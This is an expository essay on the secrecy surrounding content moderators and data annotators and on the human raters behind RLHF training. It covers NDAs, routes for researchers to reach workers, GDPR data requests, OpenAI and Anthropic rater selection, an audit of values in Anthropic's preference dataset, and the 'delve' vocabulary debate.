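Workers often don't know who the client is, either. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) found a project on the platform Telus, code-named "Spoofy Doo", that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security footage, without revealing who wanted them. Fortmann's interviewees said the Manila firms used codewords for Facebook. Silva's investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

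Dias also cites a report that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the United States military through the data company Appen. Some of them might have refused the work if they had known, or done it badly on purpose. If an interviewer asked them now, they could only guess what they would have done, because they never faced the choice.

Guidelines and training materials are usually confidential too. In its terms of use, Appen tells workers not to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups. Vendors have a commercial reason to enforce such rules, because a vendor that let a visitor copy a client's guidelines could well lose the client. Amazon, which recommends certain vendors to its cloud customers, checks whether their employees sign NDAs, but Silva found no indication that it also checks their working conditions.

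### Reasons for secrecy

Sana Ahmad (2018), in *A risk worth taking*, lists three reasons social media companies have given for treating moderation as an industrial secret: protecting moderators' identities, guarding the companies' technology, and avoiding further liability. The first is a good reason to withhold moderators' names, but it doesn't explain why a moderator who is willing to be identified should have to stay silent.

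Companies can make a stronger case for secrecy by citing users' privacy. In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* describes recordings of people having sex, going to the toilet and handling bank details. A researcher sitting beside these workers would have seen the same recordings without the consent of the people in them. But if the workers had kept quiet, as their employer presumably wanted, the people who bought the glasses might never have learned that strangers were watching the footage.

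Platforms can also argue that secrecy stops people from evading the rules. A platform that published its full list of slurs would show abusive users which misspellings still got through. This is a good reason to hide the current list, but a weaker one for hiding five-year-old rules or a general explanation of how moderators should treat reclaimed slurs, since these would help researchers more than abusive users.

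None of these reasons justifies secrecy about working hours or accuracy targets, which the Sama agreements also cover. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee want to limit NDAs to proprietary data and let workers talk freely about their conditions. This would make pay and trauma much easier to study, but it would help research on moral judgment less, because clients would probably say that the guidelines and the items are proprietary data.

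### Entry with the company's help

A vendor can make an exception to its secrecy for researchers, as the Indian annotation centres did for Chandhiramowuli and colleagues. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) draws on visits to three Sama centres, two in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, in April and May 2023, at the invitation of Sama's senior managers. The researchers watched people work, read internal documents and interviewed 46 workers and managers.

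Sama arranged most of the interviews and hosted them in its meeting rooms. The researchers had asked for a mix of genders, roles and shifts, but didn't know how else the company chose people. Some workers said managers had invited them personally. To check what they heard, the researchers also interviewed current and former employees they had found without Sama's help, and kept these employees' names from the company.

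Workers will evidently criticise an employer in its own building, at least about their pay and contracts. Managers said that most employees had yearly contracts, but most workers said theirs lasted one or three months, and some had contracts for a week. One worker, interviewed on a Friday, had no contract for the following week.

Workers in company-arranged interviews may be less willing to admit that they ignore a guideline than to complain about low wages. Managers already know that the wages are low, but a worker who says she disregards the client's definition of violence is confessing to poor performance, and workers at Sama who continued to perform poorly could be out of the company in six weeks. These interviews are therefore probably better evidence about working conditions than about moral disagreement.

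The visits did reveal that Sama's monitoring software classed people as "idle" when their hands were off the keyboard, which workers outside might not have thought to mention. The software would therefore record an annotator as idle if they stopped to think about whether a picture was degrading.

### Ways around the company

Researchers can also recruit workers through an agency or a union. Partnership on AI's *Appendix 2* explains how the nonprofit, which studies the effects of AI, chose between these routes for a study of AI at work. It used a professional recruiter in India and the United States. In sub-Saharan Africa it recruited through a company that employed data annotators. As precautions, the company sent the invitations to personal email addresses, people took part in their own time on their own devices, and the company agreed in writing to receive only general themes. Partnership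 on AI decided against unions, partly because few existed in these jobs and partly because it doubted that their members would be representative.

Other researchers and reporters meet workers privately and change their names. For *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a Sama moderator she calls Wabe, who came across his friends' faces in the material after only a few weeks. Ranta gave the women in her zine pseudonyms to keep them safe. Pseudonyms probably also make people more candid. But to keep a moderator from being identified, a careful writer may also have to leave out his home town, religion and family history, which could help readers understand why he judged a post as he did.

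| Route | Examples | What it can show | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company permission | Chandhiramowuli and colleagues; Muldoon and colleagues | People working at their screens; how managers score them | Managers may choose who talks, and workers may hide rule-breaking |
| Recruitment agency | Partnership on AI | Accounts that the employer didn't arrange | Without the employer's permission, workers may be less frank |
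| Union or workers' group | Pidoux and colleagues | Experience across several employers | Organised workers and former employees are overrepresented |
| Private or pseudonymous interviews | Roberts; Hellerstein | Disagreement that workers hide from managers | People who fear the NDA stay away; nobody can check the posts they describe |
| Workers' online groups | Dias | Shortcuts and advice that workers share | People with problems are more likely to post |
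| Leaked documents | TIME | The exact wording of a rule or question | Whoever leaks them chooses them, and they may be incomplete |
| Long personal approach | The directors of *The Cleaners* | How a few people talk about their work once they trust the interviewer | The few who agree may be unusually brave or unhappy |
| Legal requests | Tighanimine and colleagues | Contracts and other personnel records | Companies decide what to keep and what counts as personal data |

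Fear of NDAs could distort research on moral judgment in particular. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 workers in four countries. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee report that 75 of the 105 people approached in Colombia and 68 of the 110 approached in Kenya declined to be interviewed. Local organisers blamed NDAs, though some people may have declined because they were busy or mistrusted strangers.

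People who are willing to risk breaking an NDA may also be more willing to depart from a guideline. Suppose 50 of 100 moderators sometimes follow their conscience instead of the rules. If 60% of those 50 agree to an interview but only 20% of the other 50 do, the researcher will interview 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, and may conclude that three-quarters of moderators sometimes follow their conscience. If managers picked the sample, the estimate could instead be too low.

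Dias reached workers through the online groups where they help each other with tasks. Brazilians working for Meta through Appen had to classify 40 posts and advertisements an hour, many of them about politics. Under pressure and without adequate guidelines, they often asked ChatGPT, a practice that a company would be unlikely to show a visitor. If a worker copied ChatGPT's answer, the label recorded the chatbot's judgment as the worker's own. A researcher who later concluded from such labels that Brazilian annotators had moderate political views might be mistaking ChatGPT's views for theirs.

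Leaked documents can preserve wording that witnesses have forgotten. TIME's document about the erotic story recorded the Kenyan labeller's question, but no reply. Companies sometimes leak material by accident. Tighanimine and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that Scale AI, a large data vendor, had exposed sensitive information about its clients in public Google Docs. Such documents might contain a client's rules, but a researcher would still need to find out whether workers had read them.

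The directors of *The Cleaners* spent their first eight months travelling between Berlin and Manila to find the firms and win workers' trust, according to Cabana. They told Fortmann that it took about a year to understand the network of outsourcing companies. Taking this long to build trust can persuade workers to talk about guilt or faith, which they might not mention in a 45-minute interview. But workers still won't have permission to bring a day's posts with them, and few researchers have the resources to repeat the process with enough moderators to make comparisons.

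### Requests under European data-protection law

Workers can sometimes use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, to force a company to hand over records. The law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of any such data an organisation holds about them, and Article 20 lets them receive data in a machine-readable form so that they can use it elsewhere. Under Article 12, the organisation has a month to respond and can take two more in complex cases.

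The law can also help people outside Europe. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that an organisation must comply if it moves personal data into or out of the EU, wherever the person lives. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands. Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied instead, but they provided some of the records after the workers insisted. The argument therefore partly worked, though no court has tested it in these cases.

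Between November 2024 and March 2025, five workers requested the data that their former employers held about them, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama. (The paper lists the two Sama workers under Nigeria, but their contracts were with Sama's Kenyan companies.) Each worker first listed the data they knew the company had collected, so they would notice if anything was missing. They asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, then sent a detailed list of what they wanted. When a company withheld something, they followed up as many as three times, but only one of them received more documents as a result.

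Sama accepted requests by email. Teleperformance made people use an online form that didn't let them request access and portability together, so they had to start again for the second request. The company sent one worker a broken link to a different form.

Sama disclosed much more than Teleperformance did. Both former Sama workers received their contracts, NDAs, work permits and warning letters, though the company removed a performance rating from one worker's file. The other worker's salary review showed a rating of 0 and a raise of 1,400 shillings, and she couldn't tell how the company had measured her performance. Contracts from both companies promised bonuses for meeting targets but didn't state the targets.

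Of the three Teleperformance workers, one got a contract, another got an appointment letter and the third got neither. The company also sent all three a link to their payslips. Two no longer had the login details, and the other could see the payslips but not download them.

Teleperformance told one of them that it had once held appraisals, training records, security footage and logs of computer use, but that it deleted these after an employee had been out of the system for more than 12 or 20 months. The appraisals and logs might have helped show how often analysts overruled a moderator. Researchers who want such records will need to work with current employees, who have the most to lose by asking for them.

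The documents came from the companies, so they are more reliable than memories of the same contracts. But the five people who requested them appear to be the paper's five union co-authors, including Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, so this source too depends on a small circle of activists. The documents also contain little about how anyone moderated. None of the files that Tighanimine and colleagues list appears to contain moderation guidelines or a record of decisions on particular posts.

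### The supply-chain map

Pidoux and colleagues, largely the same team, tried to find out who does data work in Africa and for whom. They combined information from company websites with what union members knew from their own jobs, which helped because companies change their names and describe their work vaguely. They identified 17 firms. Six have headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Ten currently operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries.

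The firms mostly serve North American and European clients. The researchers found client information for only seven firms, whose clients included Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the car-parts company Lear. They acknowledge that the map mainly reflects what the union knew about East and West Africa.

Silva used public sources to identify at least 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them. A researcher can use lists like these to help guess whose guidelines a labeller in Nairobi was applying, but not to link a particular label to a particular client, because large clients use many vendors and a vendor such as Sama works for many clients.

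### What can happen to workers who talk

Pidoux and colleagues also surveyed 81 data workers through the union's network. Of the 63 who answered a question about the problems they had faced, 52 said they feared reprisals for speaking up, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements, and 40 chose unclear job expectations and guidelines. A worker could have chosen that last answer because her shifts were unpredictable, so it is not clear evidence of how often workers had to interpret the rules.

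Sixty-seven of the 81 respondents were unemployed at the time, and they may have felt freer to answer than people who still had a job to protect. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, so the survey provides less evidence about other vendors.

Workers have some reason to be afraid. According to Pidoux and colleagues, several of the union's spokespeople are on industry blacklists and at least three have no stable work. The union members among the authors believe they lost their jobs partly because of their activism. A former moderator suing Meta and Sama, whom Muthoni identifies only by the code name MAE, accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing those who don't comply. These accounts come from people in a dispute with their employers, and Meta and Sama may see the dismissals differently.

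Talking to reporters may also put colleagues' jobs at risk. Less than two months after the Swedish newspapers published the story about the smart glasses, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which sent redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards. Even if the story had nothing to do with Meta's decision, other workers could easily conclude that giving an interview might lead to mass layoffs.

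### Guidelines, items and decisions together

A moderator from Tigray, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Aman, recalled that during the war the system flagged posts that were "very ambiguous". Reporters reached workers like him partly by circulating a survey in encrypted chat groups. His account is believable and fits what Gebrekidan's colleagues said. But readers can't see the posts, the rule he had to apply or what he decided, so they can't tell whether he was interpreting the rule morally or struggling with a badly written one.

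Suppose a Tigrayan moderator removed a video of a burning village, captioned "Never forget who did this." The table below shows what a researcher could conclude from different parts of the record.

| What the researcher has | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| The video and the decision | Whether the guidelines required removal, in which case the moderator's own view may have played no part |
| The guidelines and the decision | Whether the video was a threat or a news report, and so whether the moderator followed the rule |
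| The guidelines and the video | What the moderator really did, since people may remember the decision they wish they had made |

With all three, the researcher could see whether the guidelines left room for judgment and how the moderator used it. She would still have to ask for the moderator's reasons, preferably on the same day.

Because of this secrecy, nobody outside the companies can say how often moderators make moral judgments. At the 50 seconds per post that Gebrekidan reported, a moderator would review about 130,000 posts in a year of 230 eight-hour shifts. A moderator who describes ten agonising posts from that year may have forgotten hundreds of others or found the rest easy, and an interviewer can't tell which from the account alone.

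The reason for a correction is equally hard to find out. A quality analyst who restored the video might have been applying an exception for news, or she might have sympathised with the people who filmed it. The accuracy score would fall by the same amount either way. A difference between the overall removal rates of Tigrayan and Amhara moderators would not reveal much either, since they might simply have received different posts.

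A current moderator could request part of this record under the GDPR, since a log of her own decisions is arguably information about her. The company could object that the posts contain other people's personal data and that the guidelines belong to the client. If both objections succeeded, she would receive a long list of times and labels, and neither she nor a researcher could work out from it why she had chosen each label.

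## Raters who compare chatbot answers

There is much less fieldwork on raters who compare chatbot answers than on moderators. The fullest descriptions of these raters appear in technical papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022, and developers have disclosed less since then. A union survey adds testimony from American raters, and two linguistic studies used online experiments that imitate the work. None of this research involved sitting beside a paid rater and asking why one answer seemed better than the other.

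### How OpenAI chose its raters

Ouyang and colleagues used four tests to choose InstructGPT's 40 or so raters. Besides checking agreement about sensitive passages, they compared candidates' rankings of model outputs with their own, using the same soft cut-off. They also had candidates write replies to sensitive requests and looked for an average grade of about 6 out of 7. They couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so they relied on their question about cultural groups' sensitive speech to get a varied team.

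These tests could conflict. Suppose the researchers left a passage containing *malaun*, an insult for Hindus, unflagged because they didn't know the word. A Bangladeshi candidate who flagged it would have the knowledge they are looking for, but her agreement score would fall.

Selecting raters by how often they agree with the researchers can also remove moral views before any rating begins. Suppose 20 of 100 test passages mock religion, and a devout candidate finds all 20 offensive while the researchers find none offensive. If she agrees with the researchers on about 90% of the other 80 passages, she scores 72% overall and will probably be rejected. If only 10 passages had mocked religion, she would have scored 81% and passed. Her view of blasphemy therefore reaches the dataset only if the test contains few passages about it. Someone who later noticed that the raters seldom objected to jokes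 about religion might mistake this effect of the hiring test for a common human preference.

Screening raters by agreement is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the training method, describes agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria. This is sensible because people who read English poorly or click at random also disagree with the researchers, but an agreement score can't distinguish them from the devout candidate.

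OpenAI's figures don't show how much moral variety the screening removed. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while an unscreened group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had left only like-minded people, the screened group should have agreed more often. However, the two groups may have rated different material, and so few prompts asked for a moral judgment that raters could have disagreed sharply about blasphemy without much effect on either figure.

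About three-quarters of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35, and 17 had a degree. All 19 said the instructions were clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. They could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. This account is much more positive than the one from Nairobi, but OpenAI, the client, ran the survey, and fewer than half of the contractors replied.

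### What the guidelines left open

In OpenAI's final evaluations, helpfulness usually came last. Raters could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly more harmful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as a loan application or therapy. If two answers were similarly helpful but harmful in different ways, raters were told to ask which was more likely to harm the end user.

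In the example of the cousin's loan, that question favours answer A, the refusal, because lending would risk the user's savings and the cousin is not the user. But the guidelines also count "social harm to people", and a rater whose own family pools its money might think that refusing a cousin does more social harm than lending. She would also have to decide whether a family loan is as high-stakes as a loan application.

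A rater who couldn't decide between two answers could mark them as tied, which OpenAI encouraged when the answers were of similar quality. But the researchers dropped tied pairs when they trained the reward model, so the rater's uncertainty would have had no effect on it.

OpenAI also reduced the moral interpretation it asked of raters. Early in the project, raters judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violence or denigrated a protected class. A rater can usually tell whether an output contains violence without deciding whether the violence would hurt anybody.

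Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the preferences of the raters, the researchers and OpenAI's customers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. They also acknowledged that the raters' preferences depended partly on their instructions, on who gave those instructions, and on being paid for the work.

### Anthropic's more open instructions

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

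Researchers at Anthropic recruited experienced workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and later hired others through Upwork. At one point, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed workers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not on whether they agreed with Anthropic's choices. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers better.

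This avoided the problem of the devout candidate but introduced other filters. Anthropic had tried workers from other countries and found their data considerably worse, though it relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Some of that work may well have been careless, but an American researcher making a quick check could also have mistaken an unfamiliar idea of a good answer for bad judgment. According to *Decoding Alignment*, 68% of the raters were White and more than 70% had a university degree.

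Anthropic's raters wrote messages to the model, which replied with two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer, while in others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. Suppose a rater poses as a jealous husband and asks how to read his wife's messages. One answer explains how, and the other refuses and lectures him about trust. A rater trying to provoke the model would choose the explanation because it is more harmful, but one asking for help who cared only about getting the task done might choose it because it is more useful. The same choice can therefore express approval or disapproval, depending on the task. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their term for a reward model) trained mainly on one kind of conversation did much worse than chance on the other.

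The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement, so the figure corrected for chance is about 0.26. Some of the disagreement had nothing to do with values, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that looser selection let in a wider range of values. The researchers had told raters that "lying isn't helpful", yet raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, probably because they hadn't clicked on them.

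Another result suggests that some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Anthropic's largest preference model, which had learned from the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Individual slips tend to cancel out when a model learns from thousands of choices, but a moral difference shared by most raters would remain. The improvement was small, so real differences between the raters and the researchers may also explain some of the disagreement.

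### An audit of the values in Anthropic's data

Anthropic published its dataset of comparisons. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) used philosophical literature to list seven groups of values, then assigned one group to each of 6,501 preferences from the dataset. For instance, they chose "duty and accountability" for a conversation in which the user wanted to rob a dentist and the assistant called it a bad idea.

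Information seeking accounted for 37% of the sample and wisdom or knowledge for 31%. Justice and human or animal rights made up the smallest share, at 3%. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresent social and civic values, and worry about models trained on so few examples of them.

The audit reflects what people discussed with the model more than what they preferred. Someone who asks where to get a flu vaccination is seeking information whichever answer the rater chooses. If the raters had favoured certain values, those values should appear more often in the answers they chose than in those they rejected. Obi and colleagues trained a model to classify the whole dataset, and the results for the two sets were almost the same. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both sets, while wisdom or knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen set and 33.71% of the rejected one.

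The raters may have had moral preferences that this audit missed. The two versions of a conversation are identical until the last answer, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the part that differed. The categories are also broad. A kind refusal to help rob the dentist and a contemptuous one would both count as duty, although a rater might care a great deal about the difference. A better audit would remove the shared text and compare only the final answers.

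Obi and colleagues also found offensive answers among the preferred ones. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the preferred answer proposed calling them "Wombo". The rater may not have approved of this answer, since a preference label only records a comparison. The rejected answer may have been worse, and raters had no way to reject both.

Because the dataset is public, a few dozen Americans' ideas of a harmful answer may have affected other companies' chatbots as well as Anthropic's. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the dataset at least 109,200 times and used it in more than 156 models. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Meta included it in the data for Llama 2's reward models, alongside about 1.4 million comparisons of its own.

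### What developers now disclose

*Decoding Alignment* examines what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba have published about six families of models. It asks ten questions about each family, including who chose the values, how the company selected raters, and what they were supposed to do when values conflicted. Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama contain detailed answers. From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI gives no further information about how it hires raters or who they are.

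Google's documents are vaguer still. The report on its first Gemma models says little about the human raters except that Google collected pairs of preferences from them. For Gemini, Google says it considered diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity in "certain" projects, but does not make clear whether these included comparing answers.

Secrecy probably explains some of this. *Decoding Alignment* also suggests that developers may be more interested in reporting new capabilities, have nothing new to say about human feedback, or be using less of it. The 2022 studies describe the raters of that time, and today's raters may not resemble OpenAI's 40 contractors or Anthropic's 20 busiest workers.

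### Did African raters teach chatbots to "delve"?

Because so little is known about the raters, people have tried to work out who they are from the chatbots' prose. Chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". In 2024, Hern put forward a now popular explanation that some raters come from countries, such as Nigeria, where "delve" is more common in English. The raters supposedly preferred answers that sounded like their own English, and training then exaggerated the habit.

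This explanation holds only if companies used many African raters for comparisons, and there is little evidence that they did. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who gave their details, one was Zimbabwean and none were Nigerian or Kenyan. The Kenyans at Sama labelled passages for a safety filter, which would not have taught ChatGPT a writing style. Companies may have hired more African raters for later models, but their documents don't show whether they did.

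The words would also have to be more common in African English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and whose frequency in scientific abstracts had jumped since 2020. They searched collections of text from different national varieties of English and did not find the words especially common in any variety. This is evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. In a collection that small, a word used a few times per million could easily look as rare in one variety as in any other.

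There is better evidence that human feedback of some kind contributed to chatbots' overuse of certain words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. Both continued the same scientific abstracts. The earlier version used "nuanced" once or twice in 2.3 million words, while the later one used it more than 100 times in 2.2 million. The later version had also gone through other kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters.

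Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people online, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts. After the researchers excluded inattentive and very fast participants, about 4,000 choices remained. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words that chatbots use especially often 52.4% of the time. This slight preference would be hard to notice in any one rater, but training can enlarge it. In the idealised case described earlier, with β at 5, a model that had produced the two versions equally often would produce the preferred one about 62% of the time after training.

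The experiment supports the idea that raters' tastes influence a chatbot's vocabulary. It doesn't support the part about Africa, because it had no American or British participants, who might have shown the same preference. It also couldn't test "delve", because the researchers had removed texts containing the word, which many people now associate with AI and dislike. In their earlier experiment, participants seemed to become wary when an abstract opened with "delve".

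A fair test would show the same pairs of answers to people in Lagos, Manila and Ohio who had never heard the complaint about "delve". If, for example, the Nigerians chose the "delve" version 57% of the time and the others 51%, the theory would look much stronger. For now, human feedback is a plausible cause of chatbots' odd vocabulary, but the guess that it comes from raters who speak African English is unsupported. Likewise, if a chatbot's moral advice about families sounds Filipino or Californian, its tone alone can't establish where its raters grew up.

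### Raters for Google and other companies

Recent testimony comes mainly from the United States. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so workers with complaints are probably overrepresented. The respondents had many kinds of jobs, and only some compared chatbot answers.

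Half of the respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and another 36% said they were very unclear. A Texas worker for GlobalLogic, one of Google's vendors, had to reach 97% accuracy, but the instructions didn't cover the wide range of AI answers in the daily tasks.

Some raters disputed that there was one right answer. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, said that the projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective". This worker, a business expert, had received a lower mark from a reviewer who was not one. Workers could appeal, but managers often advised them to raise their average by doing more good work instead. That may be sound advice for keeping the job, but it leaves the disputed mark in place and the client never hears the argument.

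Time limits affected how carefully raters could judge. Several described limits of about five minutes. Reading two 400-word answers at 240 words a minute takes about 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds to check the facts and decide which answer is better. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran over its maximum time expired and the worker wasn't paid for it. Most workers who were given time estimates said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimate was too short. The hardest items are then the least likely to be judged carefully, as at the Indian annotation centres.

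AWU-CWA and TechEquity, citing TechCrunch, report that Google also changed its guidance on specialised answers that raters lacked the expertise to judge. It had encouraged raters to skip these answers, but from late 2024 it encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow the pharmacology in two medical answers can still judge their tone, and may prefer the one that sounds more confident or more caring. Her preference label would not show that she had ignored the pharmacology.

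Some raters' judgments may have come from a chatbot. Andrew Lauzon, who rated answers for GlobalLogic, said that workers who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, instead of researching it themselves. The Brazilian workers who consulted ChatGPT, by contrast, did so on their own initiative. If Lauzon's colleagues followed the instruction, some of the human feedback Google collected on Gemini came from Gemini itself.

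These accounts are good evidence that pressure and unclear standards interfere with careful rating. They are much weaker evidence about moral interpretation, since none of the workers describes choosing between two answers to a moral question. A rater's account of a case like the cousin's loan, with both answers and the guidelines available, would be better evidence of moral interpretation than another hundred survey responses about deadlines.

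### AI feedback, constitutions and specialists

Methods such as Constitutional AI let developers replace some human comparisons with a model's own judgments. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Meta described most of Llama 3's training data as model-generated in its documentation, and that Alibaba has also moved toward model-generated data for Qwen. By 2025, at least some developers were clearly using more AI-generated data than human data.

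The public evidence doesn't support the conclusion that general raters have become unnecessary. Anthropic was still buying comparisons for Claude 4. Llama 3's annotators compared answers and sometimes edited the better one, which gave Meta a third, preferred version. It is unclear from other recent documents whether or how developers use human comparisons. *Decoding Alignment* was last updated in September 2025, so it can't show how far the shift had gone by late 2026. AI feedback had replaced a share of ordinary comparisons by then, but there is no good basis for estimating how large a share.

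A written constitution moves some moral decisions from many raters to the few people who write it. Anthropic presented Claude's constitution as a way to make explicit the values that would otherwise be implicit in raters' choices. The constitution draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Outsiders can read these principles and object to them, which they can't do with the private reasons of 20 workers on Mechanical Turk.

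But a constitution needs interpretation, just as guidelines do. Suppose one principle is to protect the user's independence and another is to respect non-Western perspectives. The first seems to support refusing to lend to the cousin, and the second might support lending what the user can spare. Unless the constitution ranks the principles, the model has to weigh them, and the weight it gives each will depend on its earlier training. If that training included human comparisons, the raters who made them still have some influence on the answer, even though they were never asked about this case.

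*Decoding Alignment* describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which about 1,000 American adults contributed to a constitution for training a model. The resulting model showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's standard constitution, which suggests that the public can improve on a company's draft in some respects. But Americans might agree on a rule about family loans that would puzzle people in Manila.

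People also check the AI judges. One worker on Google projects told the survey, "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks." Chatbot users may also supply comparisons. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses, and presume that OpenAI uses such choices for training. If so, some preference labels come from people with no guidelines, screening or accuracy target. These users are freer than paid raters to follow their own values, but they may choose whichever answer flatters them.

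The evidence on paid specialists is patchier. Vendors recruit them, but a worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted experts in areas of biology, then gave them the same work as everyone else apart from one task. This is one person's experience, and other projects may use specialists properly, but it shows that a vendor can advertise for experts without using their expertise in the labels.

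Specialists can settle only some of the questions that medical answers raise. A rater in Arkansas was alarmed when a model suggested that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. The rater called the claim "completely false". Some clinical trials have found that ginkgo eases the symptoms, so a neurologist might have judged the answer overconfident instead of false. The rater also worried that people might treat themselves and put off seeing a doctor. A neurologist could estimate how dangerous that delay would be, but has no special authority on the moral question of whether a chatbot should still mention ginkgo to an adult who can't afford a doctor.

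## Studies that ask raters to explain their labels

Raters who work for chatbot companies have said little in public about why they prefer one answer to another. Researchers can learn something about this outside a workplace by recruiting people online and asking them to explain their labels. Two recent studies did so, one with images and one with short advertisements. A third study looked for people who contradicted themselves, and argued that some responses used in RLHF are not preferences.

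### Comments on AI-generated images

For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They chose participants of different genders, ages and ethnicities but did not try to make the sample demographically representative. Each person judged about 50 AI-generated images, along with the written requests that produced them. The requests came from a collection that people had written to make image generators produce unsafe pictures.

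Participants scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. They also ticked reasons, such as violence or stereotyping, and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, about one for every six images they judged. A third of the participants wrote none, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each, so the comments mostly reflect the reasoning of people inclined to explain their judgments.

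Many comments gave reasons that the form didn't offer. One image, made in response to a request for red paint, showed a sleeping man covered in red. Most people who gave a reason called it violent. One of them may have missed the word "paint", while another who chose the same label may have read it and worried that the image would distress viewers who wouldn't see the request. Other participants judged the request as well as the picture, although the instructions asked about the picture: "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Some treated drawing errors as evidence of suffering, and one described a distorted face as "indicative of pain".

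Participants usually thought an image would harm other people more than it harmed them. On average, 79% gave higher scores for harm to others and 11% gave higher scores for harm to themselves. The gap between the two scores was modest, at 0.36 points for men and 0.22 for women on a scale from 0 to 4. It was 0.34 for White participants and 0.14 for Black participants, who reported more harm to themselves than White participants did. Wang and colleagues suspected that women and non-White participants were reacting to pictures of people like themselves, but removing those pictures barely changed the gaps.

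A harm score can therefore be a prediction about other people, like those that moderators in Manila had to make about users abroad. The form didn't define "others". A participant who scored a bloody picture 1 for herself and 3 for others might have been thinking of children or of her mother. If a client had asked her only how harmful the picture was, nobody could have known which score she would give.

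Participants also agreed with each other more about harm to others (0.66 on the study's agreement measure) than about harm to themselves (0.57), although the paper's text reports the reverse. They may have shared an idea, not necessarily an accurate one, of what upsets the public. In one case involving a racial slur against Black people, every Black participant labelled the image safe and everyone else labelled it unsafe.

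Wang and colleagues also say that guidelines influenced the moral judgments behind people's comments, but their experiment can't establish this because everyone received the same instructions. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to look for six kinds of moral concern (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). It detected none in the instructions, but at least one in 7.0% of the image requests and 24.4% of the comments. When a request contained moral language, 30.2% of the comments did too, compared with 24.7% for other requests. The material people were judging thus seems to have had a small effect on their moral language.

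These instructions were also unusual because they asked people to "actively refer to your unique values and your personal experiences", whereas the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia were supposed to do what the client expected. The comments are good evidence of how people reason when a researcher invites them to use their own values, but weaker evidence that they would use them under a client's rules.

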